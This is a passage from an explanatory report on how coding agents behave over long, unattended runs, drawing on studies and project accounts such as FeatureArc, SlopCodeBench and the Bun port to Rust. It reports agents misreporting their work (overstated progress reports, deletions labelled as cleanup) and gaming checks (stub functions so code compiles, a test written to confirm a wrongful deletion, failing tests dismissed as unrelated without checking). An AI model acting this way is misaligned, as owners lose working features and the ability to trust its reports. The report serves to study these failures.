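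A check for deleted files can't detect functionality that the agent removes from within a file. Wynter later tried to build all 851 versions that had counted as repairs across the study, and read their diffs. In 21 of them, all in Python, the agent had kept the file but deleted a validator, a piece of code that rejects bad input. Eight of these came from runs with the deletion check on. Another 50 versions didn't compile. After these corrections, Fable's repair rate with the full checker falls from 100% to 93%, and its rate when working alone stays at 45%.

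An owner can get a rough deletion check from Git, which can list the files that existed at one commit and are missing at another:

```bash
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=D START END
```

`START` and `END` are the first and last commits of the run. The list won't include a validator deleted from a file that still exists, and someone still has to decide whether each listed file was meant to be deleted.

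These rates may differ in an ordinary edit-and-test loop. The agents could not compile code or run tests, so no failing test could prompt them to restore a deleted feature. The defects were artificial and the features were new, and deleting an older file that many others depend on would cause more visible damage. The scoring may also be too harsh in some cases, because an agent that moved the new code into an existing file and deleted the original file could be counted as having removed the feature.

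Wynter works for the company that sells CodeAssure, and the checker already covered the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke. Both are reasons for caution about how much the checker helped. They matter less for the 44 removals by Fable alone, because neither those runs nor the scoring used the checker. The outcome of every run is public, but the diffs are available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can recheck the statistics more easily than the scoring.

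Requiring a person's approval to delete files may be another safeguard. An earlier study by Wynter had this rule, and an unattended run couldn't get approval. Agents in that study with the same checker repaired 91 to 100% of a different set of changes. Wynter thinks the restriction may explain part of the difference but didn't test this.

### Cleanup that deletes something still in use

The agents in Wynter's experiment were not told to delete anything, but deletion was the whole task in *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took current versions of 34 Python projects and put back code that the developers had deleted, choosing code that made some tests fail. The agent had to find and delete the obsolete code while keeping everything the current version needs. On average, a perfect solution deleted 257 lines across 16 files.

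GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks. In the rest, its agent left at least one test file failing because it had either not restored everything or broken something else.

In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed before the agent started, so the researchers could check for regressions. They found regressions in 115 of the 791 runs on these tasks, about one in seven, and every model caused some. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also got at least one failing test file to pass, so an owner who saw only the repaired tests would think the cleanup had gone well.

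One of the regressions happened in explainshell, a program that explains command lines. An agent using the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. For the shop, such a test might read:

```python
def test_gift_messages_are_gone():
    assert not hasattr(Order, "gift_message")
```

The agent's test passed because the deletion had worked. One of the project's own tests then failed when it called the missing method.

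A test like this is reasonable when an owner has asked to retire a feature, because it confirms that the code is gone, but it can't show that deleting the code was right. If the deletion was a mistake and the test stays in the suite, the mistake becomes harder to undo, because the test fails as soon as a later session restores gift messages. The test that expected 50 for ten items had the same effect.

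The researchers hid the project's validation tests from the agents, so Kimi K3 couldn't have run the one that exposed its mistake. An agent in a normal loop with the full suite available would probably have seen that failure, so the count of 115 may be higher than it would be in such a loop. The count may also miss some regressions, because a test file that was already failing couldn't count as one however much more the agent broke. The researchers also couldn't check the remaining 87 tasks for regressions, because every test file in them failed from the start.

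When Yuan and colleagues told three of the models only to repair the program, without mentioning obsolete code, the share of old code the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. Together with Wynter's results, this suggests that the task and the instructions affect how much code an agent deletes, although the two studies used different models.

Refactoring can also remove behaviour unintentionally. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) had six models simplify or speed up small Python programs, then compared the outputs of the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19 to 35% of the new versions behaved differently on at least one input, even though the prompt told the model to leave the code alone if it couldn't change it safely. The existing tests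 missed about a fifth of these changed versions.

Across all the models, about 6% of the rewritten programs changed behaviour but passed every test. The models were old, and the best of them was GPT-4o, so current agents may do considerably better. The comparison also counts any difference in output, which could be a lost feature, a new fault or a harmless change on an input nobody would use.

### When deleting code and tests is correct

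An owner can't simply forbid agents to delete tests, because some work requires it. Companies often put a new feature behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on or off without changing the program. Once everyone has the feature, the flag and the old code are no longer needed. If the shop had tried out its discount rule this way, the code might read:

```python
if flags.is_on("discount_from_ten"):
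    total = total_with_discount_from_ten(order)
else:
    total = total_with_discount_from_twenty(order)
```

If all customers now get the discount from ten items, the agent should keep the second line and delete the fourth, together with the tests for the old rule. If the owner tried the new rule and abandoned it, the agent should do the reverse. Both versions pass the tests that remain after the cleanup, so the test results can't show which version is right.

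The delivery company DoorDash has over 56,000 feature flags, of which 1,659 were out of date in May 2026. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash's agents remove the outdated ones. Leaving them in place is also risky. The paper cites a trading firm that reused an old flag by mistake and made $460 million of unintended trades in 45 minutes.

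DoorDash's system gets the missing information from outside the code. One agent checks the company's live flag service for the setting customers actually have, since the default in the code may differ. After an engineer confirms the value, a second agent, working in its own copy of the project, deletes the unused code and its tests. The edited code must pass the remaining tests and a style check, and tests must run at least 95% of the changed lines. An engineer reviews the result.

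Engineers accepted 31 of the 50 most recent cleanups as they were and 14 after minor revision. The other five needed substantial work by an engineer. On average, each cleanup took about 14 minutes and cost $4.79. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions from the 50 cleanups. However, they describe no follow-up period, and all the flags came from Kotlin projects at one company.

The coverage rule mainly protects the code that remains, because no test can run a line that the agent has deleted. It did catch some false reports, because agents sometimes miscalculated their own coverage and the company's automated build rejected the change. The evidence that a deletion is correct is the live setting and the engineer's confirmation of it.

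Six of the 14 revisions were needed because too few tests ran the changed lines. Chandratre and Datar give two accounts of the other eight. In one, the agents left dead code in all eight. In the other, they left unused variables in two and changed tests incorrectly in six. The second account would be more worrying because an incorrectly changed test can weaken the check, while leftover code is mostly untidy.

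Part of this method suits an unattended run because the engineer makes the decision before the agent starts to edit. The shop's owner could list in advance what the agent may remove and have it leave any other proposed deletion for review in the morning.

### How agents describe what they deleted

Deleting something required is a separate problem from misdescribing the deletion. The owner can act on a report such as "gift messages kept failing, so I removed them." But if the agent writes "removed unused code," the owner has no reason to look, and a later session that reads the same words in the progress notes has no reason to restore the feature.

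Removals are easier to overlook when one change serves several purposes, and agents often mix purposes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 39.9% of a sample of merged pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those that people had made without it. The most common combination was a new feature with its tests, so much of this mixing was good practice.

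In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), Horikawa, Li and colleagues searched 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects and found 51,412 refactoring operations, such as renaming a variable or moving a class. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages they did not classify as stating an intention to refactor. They interpret this as a sign that agents tidy nearby code while doing other work. This is evidence that agents mix refactoring with other changes, but not that they remove features. The percentage is rough because the search accepted words beginning with "add", "fix" or "change" as signs of an intention to refactor.

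*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much functionality is removed under a maintenance label. The study looked for potential breaking changes in Python projects, which are edits that could stop other code from working, such as deleting or renaming a public function. The table shows the share of changed files with at least one potential breaking change. A chore is routine maintenance, such as updating a dependency.

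| Type of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All tasks studied | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents broke compatibility less often than people overall, but more often in the two kinds of work where an owner would least expect it. These figures combine deletions with renamed functions and other interface changes, and some of the affected functions may have had no users. The task labels came from the dataset, so they may differ from the agents' own descriptions.

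Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by agents with the code changes. In 1.7% of them, the description clearly didn't match the code. The rate was 4.0% for chores and 3.5% for refactoring, against 1.5% for new features. When people classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, the most common problem overall was claiming work the agent hadn't done. For refactoring, the most common problem was leaving out significant changes.

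The 1.7% is probably too low, because the automatic method found only 55% of the mismatches that people identified in a test sample. The method compared the description's length with the size of the change, the kinds of file it mentioned with those edited, and its wording with the type of task. A commit that deletes gift messages but is described as removing unused code could do well on all three.

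People don't always describe their changes accurately either. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' commit messages matched their changes slightly better than people's did (a similarity of 0.72 versus 0.68), but agents' summaries of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 versus 0.88). Similarity of wording doesn't show whether deleted code was unused.

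None of these studies measures how often agents remove required functionality and call it cleanup. Measuring that would require identifying the removals and then reading how the agent described each one. Wynter's experiment identified 88 removals by agents working alone on the defective pull requests, but didn't measure how the agents described them.

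## How errors accumulate over many tested changes

If no check detects that gift messages are gone, the agent moves on to the next feature with the fault still in place. A suite that misses only a small share of faults can therefore let several through over a long run.

Suppose an agent makes *n* changes. Each has probability *q* of introducing a fault, and the suite detects a fault with probability *d*. A change then leaves an undetected fault with probability *q*(1 − *d*), so:

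expected undetected faults = *n* · *q* · (1 − *d*)

chance of no undetected faults = (1 − *q*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table uses 200 changes and a 5% chance of a fault in each. All these numbers are invented.

| Detection probability, *d* | Faults introduced | Faults missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the first row, the suite fails about eight times and the agent repairs the program each time. An owner who reads the log sees eight faults caught and may trust the suite more, but the log doesn't show the two faults the suite missed.

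### Where the formula breaks down

A fault from the fifth change goes through 195 more test runs before the end. If each run had an independent 80% chance of catching it, it would almost certainly be gone by the tenth change. But a suite that never tries an order of ten items misses the shop's discount fault every time. Rerunning the suite helps only if the fault appears intermittently or the agent later adds a test that happens to reach it. Some tests even make an old fault harder to remove, such as the one that expects 50 for ten items, which would fail if the agent fixed the fault.

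The expected number of missed faults is the same whether or not misses are independent, provided that *q*(1 − *d*) is the average probability of a missed fault per change, but the chance of missing none can differ. Suppose that half of all runs have a perfect suite and the other half have one that catches only 60% of faults. The average is still two missed faults per run, but the chance of missing none rises from 13% to about 51% because the perfect suites miss nothing. Runs with the poor suite miss four faults on average, though their owners see the same passing tests.

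The fault probability also changes during a run, because later code builds on earlier code. If the price function wrongly charges 50 for ten items and the agent then adds invoices, refunds and loyalty points that use it, those three will also be wrong, even if the agent wrote them correctly. The customer then gets four wrong results from what the formula counts as one fault.

Wrong behaviour is also only one of three things that can build up:

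- The program does the wrong thing, such as charging 50 for ten items. *FeatureArc* measures this.
- The code becomes harder to change. If the discount rule exists in four copies, the agent has to find all four to change it. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measure signs of this as well as wrong behaviour.
- The progress notes become less accurate, for example by listing the ten-item discount as tested when it wasn't. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, come closest to measuring this, although they studied agents' reports to developers and not their notes.

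### Features built on earlier mistakes

Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong released *FeatureArc* in October 2026 to test whether agents can keep extending their own code without anyone telling them what went wrong. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages taken from a real project's history. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, then support for files as input.

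The agent receives one specification at a time and works in the same session and folder throughout. It can write and run its own tests. After each stage, hidden tests check both new and pre-existing behaviour, but the agent never learns the results, and nobody undoes a failed stage. After the last stage, another hidden suite tests the whole feature on the final code.

Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of whole features did. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of whole features. Agents completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

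Much of the loss came from building on faulty code. The table shows how often a stage passed the hidden tests for its new behaviour, depending on the stage before it.

| | Previous stage passed | Previous stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| All later stages | 70.2% | 22.6% |
| Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task | 72.6% | 29.0% |
| Stages that ended with the agent's own tests green | 71.3% | 24.5% |

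The difference appeared for each of the ten agents separately and remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage, so it probably doesn't arise only because weak agents and hard tasks produce failures at every stage. The researchers also found that 47.1% of the later stages that failed did so entirely because of a fault from an earlier stage, and another 25.9% partly because of one.

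Task length alone was not much of a problem. Runs that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 67% to 78% of the time, with no downward trend. Pass rates were 5 to 6 percentage points lower in stages where the harness had compacted the context than in similar stages without compaction, and almost 48 points lower after a failed stage.

Failures cluster within runs. Overall, 28% of runs passed all their stages, whereas a little over a fifth would have done so if every stage had passed independently at the first-stage rate of 62.7%. A run that failed one stage went on to fail 85% of the remaining stages on average, and only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature.

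Agents seldom broke code that already worked. In runs where the new behaviour passed its hidden tests at every stage, 7.3% had lost some of that behaviour by the end. In runs whose finished feature worked, 3.3% had broken something else in the program. Premise 1 of the loop's reasoning, that the system did what it should at the start, therefore deserves as much suspicion as the checks on each change.

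Testing only the latest addition can hide accumulated errors. Of the 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for their last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, found a larger role for regressions. Agents worked through 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, from the histories of seven open-source projects. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% on this continuous work. The models kept adding features at a steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than they could fix them, and progress eventually stalled.

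The studies disagree partly because they count different things. *FeatureArc*'s low regression rates cover only runs whose new behaviour worked, while Deng and colleagues count regressions in all runs. An unrepaired regression also becomes an inherited fault in the next task, so the same error can belong to either category. The studies agree that errors left in place spread to later work.

### What agents conclude from their own tests

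Agents in *FeatureArc* could have found the earlier faults themselves, but in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, they never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so the main difficulty was detection.

About 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests for new behaviour had ended green, meaning that the agent's own last test run passed. Overall, 50.4% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.7% of those that ended green and 45.2% of those that ended red. A green final run should therefore hardly change an owner's estimate of whether the new behaviour works.

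That last figure doesn't mean that *d* is only 30%, because agents also found and repaired faults in the middle of a stage, before the hidden tests ran. The faults that remained were mostly ones the agent's tests couldn't detect. We can't infer much from this result about how much worse the code would have been without any tests, but it does show that a final pass on the agent's own tests is weak evidence that the code is correct.

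Testing every acceptance criterion helped only somewhat. When an agent's checks covered all the criteria, 54.9% of stages passed, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A check can cover the right criterion and still have the wrong expected result, like the test that expects 50 for ten items.

To check whether the hidden tests were unfair, the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had covered every criterion and finished with its own tests passing, but failed the hidden tests. For each stage, they identified the first expectation the agent's code had missed. This expectation was stated in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

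Failing tests had surprisingly little effect. In 367 stages, the agent stopped while its last test run was still failing. In 321 of these, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. Agents could easily have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Some of the dismissals were probably right. Nearly half of the stages that ended with failing tests still passed the hidden tests, and the agents worked without a network connection, which can make a test fail for reasons unrelated to the code. But an agent that doesn't check can't tell these failures from ones it caused. A harness that doesn't let the agent stop while tests are failing would prevent the dismissals, but it would sometimes make the agent try to repair a program that isn't broken.

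*FeatureArc* is a severe test in some respects. One failed hidden test fails the whole stage, and in 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests didn't even compile against the agent's code, often because the agent had left out a function or given it the wrong type. Such a fault can be trivial to fix, but about three quarters of the missing names were in a specification given to the agent. Three language models classified what the agents noticed and how they responded to red results. A researcher independently labelled a sample and agreed with the models on 93% of comparisons for each label.

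An unattended run differs from this setting mainly in length. The longest task in *FeatureArc* has 10 stages, whereas an overnight run may work through 200 features. Many of those features would be largely unrelated, so a fault in one might not affect the next, but a fault in the database or the login would affect far more of them. *SpecBench* supports this, since the gap between its visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program.

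### Code that becomes harder to change

A program can keep giving correct results while its code gets worse with every change. *SlopCodeBench* measures this for 15 models on 36 problems, which are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends the program it has already written. It gets the files but not the earlier conversation, so it has to read its own code to understand it.

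The specifications describe only the program's external behavior. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a given text. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, a later one adds searches by code structure, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that wrote the rules for Python directly into its search code has to rewrite a lot of it, much more than if it had kept them separate.

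Orlanski and colleagues use two measures of quality, both between 0 and 1. They call the first structural erosion. It is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

SLOC is the number of lines of source code in the function. CC is cyclomatic complexity, which for simple functions is the number of decisions plus one. The shop's `order_total` has one decision and five lines, so its mass is 2 × √5, or about 4.5. Suppose the shop has ten functions like it and a checkout function with 12 decisions and 100 lines, whose mass is 13 × √100 = 130. Erosion is then 130 / 175, or 0.74. If the agent splits the checkout into four functions with three decisions each, erosion falls to 0, although the shop behaves as before.

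The other measure is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. They counted a line once even if it was both wasteful and duplicated.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For example, the main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth and last checkpoint. Users could enter each of the program's seven options in two ways, and the agent had written separate code for each way instead of using one shared function.

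The agents also had trouble with correctness, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include all the earlier checkpoints' tests, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. On core tests alone, which cover what the specification states or shows, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at 67.3%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 66.8%.

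Averaged over the models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. It fell from 80.1% to 62.2% for error handling, and from 62.7% to 57.7% for the remaining hidden tests of new functionality. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Some of this decline in performance may have occurred because later specifications can be harder. The researchers didn't separate this effect from that of accumulated errors, which would have required giving some agents a clean program at the later checkpoints.

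The study compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects written mainly by people, sampling up to 30 versions from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

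The levels are easier to compare than the rates, because a step means something different for agents and for human projects. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole group of features, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled versions, which may be a few days or several years. The human projects are also mostly larger and still maintained, so the sample leaves out much of the code that people wrote badly and abandoned. The researchers based some of the wasteful patterns on code that agents had written, so the verbosity score is more likely to detect agents' habits than people's.

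In a further experiment with three GPT models, a prompt to avoid overlong functions, needless checks and similar faults made the code better at the beginning. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. GPT-5.4's code improved over the run, but the other two models' code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as without it. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first, had a similar but smaller effect on quality.

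Neither prompt made the programs more correct. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of checkpoints with the first prompt and 8.2% with the second, down from 14.8%. Each figure comes from one run of the benchmark, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%.

It is less clear that erosion does much harm. It had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion may matter more over hundreds of changes, but *SlopCodeBench* covers only three to eight checkpoints.

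The benchmark also can't show the effect of testing after every change, because its agents could write their own tests but never saw the benchmark's tests or their results. A good test suite might have caught many of the wrong results. It would probably have done less to prevent the erosion, because tests that check a program's output can pass even when the code is tangled.

### False entries in the progress notes

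Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that agents had given developers in real programming sessions against the record of what each agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

A separate set contained 339 such claims that the agent admitted to after a developer challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated how well the work had gone. In one case, a program kept failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the program and saw the same errors. The new code skipped every instruction it was meant to carry out, because each one began with a comment.

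In an unattended run, an agent could write such a claim straight into the progress file. It could also dismiss a failing test and record that the test fails for unrelated reasons, which would give agents in later sessions a reason to ignore the test even after a real fault makes it fail.

If each entry in a progress file had an independent 37% chance of being unreliable, the chance that five entries in a row were all reliable would be about 10%. This figure is only an illustration, because an agent may write more or less carefully when it expects another agent to read the result, and because many of the 162 reports contained claims that the evidence didn't support but that may still have been true.

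The harness can keep some of the record itself. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a two-part handoff file. The first part contains facts from the run: which files changed, the last test command and its result. The second contains the previous agent's explanation, including what it is still unsure about. If that agent wrote that everything works but the recorded test result is a failure, the next agent can see the contradiction. The recorded facts still can't reveal a fault that the test didn't cover.

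### Whether testing more often helps

If the main problem is that the test suite can't detect certain faults, running it more often should make little difference. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single repairs. Three agents each attempted 200 repair tasks under five conditions, from no test runs to as many as the agent wanted. The table shows how many of the 200 repairs were correct under four of those conditions.

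| Agent | No test runs | Budget of one | Budget of three | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 | 125 | 127 | 131 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 147 | 140 | 142 | 148 |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 | 31 | 18 | 20 |

For Claude Code and Codex together, unlimited testing raised the success rate by 1.25 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The middle columns are less informative for Claude Code because it started about six test runs per task when it was supposed to use one. When the researchers blocked test commands on half of its tasks, it solved 63 of 100 instead of 67.

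The failed repairs suggest why the effect was small. For Claude Code and Codex, 81 to 100% of the incorrect repairs had passed the checks that the agent chose to run, so running those checks again would have given the same result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes some runs in which the agent kept repeating the same tests without changing the code, even though the earlier results had been clear.

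*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small effect from writing more tests. The researchers ran four models on 500 repairs each, with prompts that either encouraged or discouraged new test files. The number of correct repairs changed by at most 13 per model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the agents didn't always follow the prompt, and many of their test files mostly printed values for the agents to read instead of checking them against an expected result.

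A small effect on one repair can matter over a long run. If the chance of a fault rises by 1.25 percentage points per change, 200 changes will produce 2.5 more faults on average. Lin and colleagues treated differences of up to 5 points as unimportant, but over 200 changes a 5-point difference adds an average of 10 faults. For most of their comparisons, they had too few tasks to rule out even a 5-point difference.

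Single repairs also can't show whether testing after every change achieves its main purpose, which is to stop a fault before other code depends on it. Deng and colleagues found that agents which explored the code and tested their work carefully kept making progress for longer on *SWE-Milestone*. But those agents chose to test more, and they may also have been better in other ways. A direct experiment would use tasks like those in *FeatureArc* and randomly assign agents to run a fixed suite after every change, only at the end of each stage, or only at the end of the task. It would then compare the finished features. The experiment should include one suite that covers the earlier stages' requirements and one that doesn't, because testing more often can help only with faults the suite can detect.

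## What reports of real long runs show

Agents have also worked for days on software that people went on to use, and some of the people who ran these projects have published accounts of them. Of the five projects below, three are large and come from AI companies, and two are small. In most of them, someone watched the work more closely than in a fully unattended run.

### Bun: a port with an existing test suite

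Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and they repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026, Bun's creator had agents translate the Zig code (535,496 lines, excluding comments) into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes 11 days of work by up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The work was divided into about 50 workflows, each a loop that handled one part of the job.

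Sumner was the only engineer in charge. For most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows, read their output and changed their instructions when he saw a problem. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on rules for translating Zig into Rust, then tried them on three files.
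2. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one agent wrote a Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. No agent compiled anything at this stage.
3. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got simple commands to run, then the tests on one machine.
5. They got the whole test suite to pass on six platforms, covering Linux, macOS and Windows.

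Sumner had to step in several times. In the second stage, agents sharing a folder interfered with each other's work by running Git commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, so he banned those commands. In the third stage, he wanted every part of the program to compile, and the agents began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the job. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stubs stopped appearing within a few hours. An unattended run that checked only the build would have accepted them.

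The test suite was a much stronger check. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, with about 1.39 million assertions. It was written for the Zig version, but it is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version too. Two days after the first run on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. The model's work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

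Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. Critics say some tests were changed so the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report. Both statements can be true, because an edited test has been neither skipped nor deleted. Some edits would be legitimate. For example, one test gives Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and expects an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version needs less memory per level, so it read the file and failed the test. The right fix is to nest the file more deeply, but in a list of changed files, that edit looks the same as one that weakens the test.

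### What Bun's tests missed

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. The shop could have the same fault in Python:

```python
assert save_message(order, text) == "saved"
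```

This line saves the gift message and checks the result. But Python ignores every `assert` when somebody starts it with the `-O` option, so the shop never saves the message. In Bun, the missing step broke automatic page reloading for some projects. The developers' own builds worked, so testing one of them couldn't have caught the bug.

Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set a block size to 64 where the Zig version used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value, but nobody replaced it. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

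The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error in how the Zig code wrote to a list, which the agents had copied into the Rust version. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have silently written past the end of the list, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error. The port made the fault visible, but for a user whose program now crashed, the change was a regression.

Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which is few for a translation of this size if the count is nearly complete. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, some of them because Rust releases memory automatically. Prisma, a database company that runs Bun for its customers, independently confirmed one improvement with a script that exposed a memory leak in the Zig version. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version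 but stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version.

Later faults are harder to attribute. The first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4.0, came out more than three months after the merge. Sumner's release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), label 15 faults as regressions in 1.4.0. One made network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less give up too early, and another stopped a common command from deleting folders. But according to Bun, 1.4 also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features, so any of these regressions may have come from that work.

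The long wait for a release is also ambiguous. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that open pull requests from the project's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days of July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists release dates that Sumner announced and missed, and reports over 5,000 open pull requests in total. These counts suggest that agents were proposing changes much faster than the project could accept them, but they don't measure faults, since many of the pull requests may be fixes or duplicates.

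### How much the tests and the original contributed

Sumner credits the test suite, the reviewing agents and his practice of correcting the loop's instructions instead of the code. He never ran the port with one of them removed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the test suite evidently caught a great deal that review had missed. By the time the 972 test files failed, the program had compiled, reviewers had seen each correction, and agents had already worked on the tests on one machine. The compiler had earlier found about 16,000 errors after two agents had reviewed every file, but that isn't a fair test of the reviewers, because nobody expected the code to compile yet.

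The working original also helped because reviewers could compare the translation with the old file, whereas reviewers of new code have to judge what it ought to do. The original supplied a working design, including what each part of the program does, so the agents never had to decide how the parts should fit together. In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, agents often missed requirements that the specifications stated outright.

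### A C compiler tested against GCC

The C compiler was a new program, and the run was closer to unattended. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Carlini ran each agent in a version of the Ralph loop. No agent was in charge, and each one claimed a task by adding a small text file to the project so that the others would choose something else.

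Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. He collected existing compiler test suites, had the agents compile well-known programs such as the database SQLite, and added tests when he noticed a recurring mistake. People didn't review each change, but Carlini kept improving the tests during the run.

When the agents tried to build the Linux kernel, all 16 kept finding the same fault and overwriting each other's repairs, because the kernel is one large job that either works or doesn't. Carlini used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a source of correct results. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, and the new compiler compiled only a random selection. If the kernel still failed, at least one file in the selection was at fault, and GCC could take over part of the selection to narrow the search. With one bad file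 among 100, halving the selection each time would find it in about seven attempts. The agents could then work on different faults in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further technique.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. Near the end of the project, though, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic testing to prevent this, but he still lists the problem among the compiler's limitations.

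The test program's fast option may have contributed to the breakages. Agents tended to spend hours running tests, so this option ran only a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so the agent could recognise a regression within it, but samples differed between agents. If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests at random, together they cover about 81% of them. With 1% samples, they cover only about 15%. An agent that relied on the fast option could break something outside its sample and still see every test it ran pass. Carlini doesn't connect the breakages to this option.

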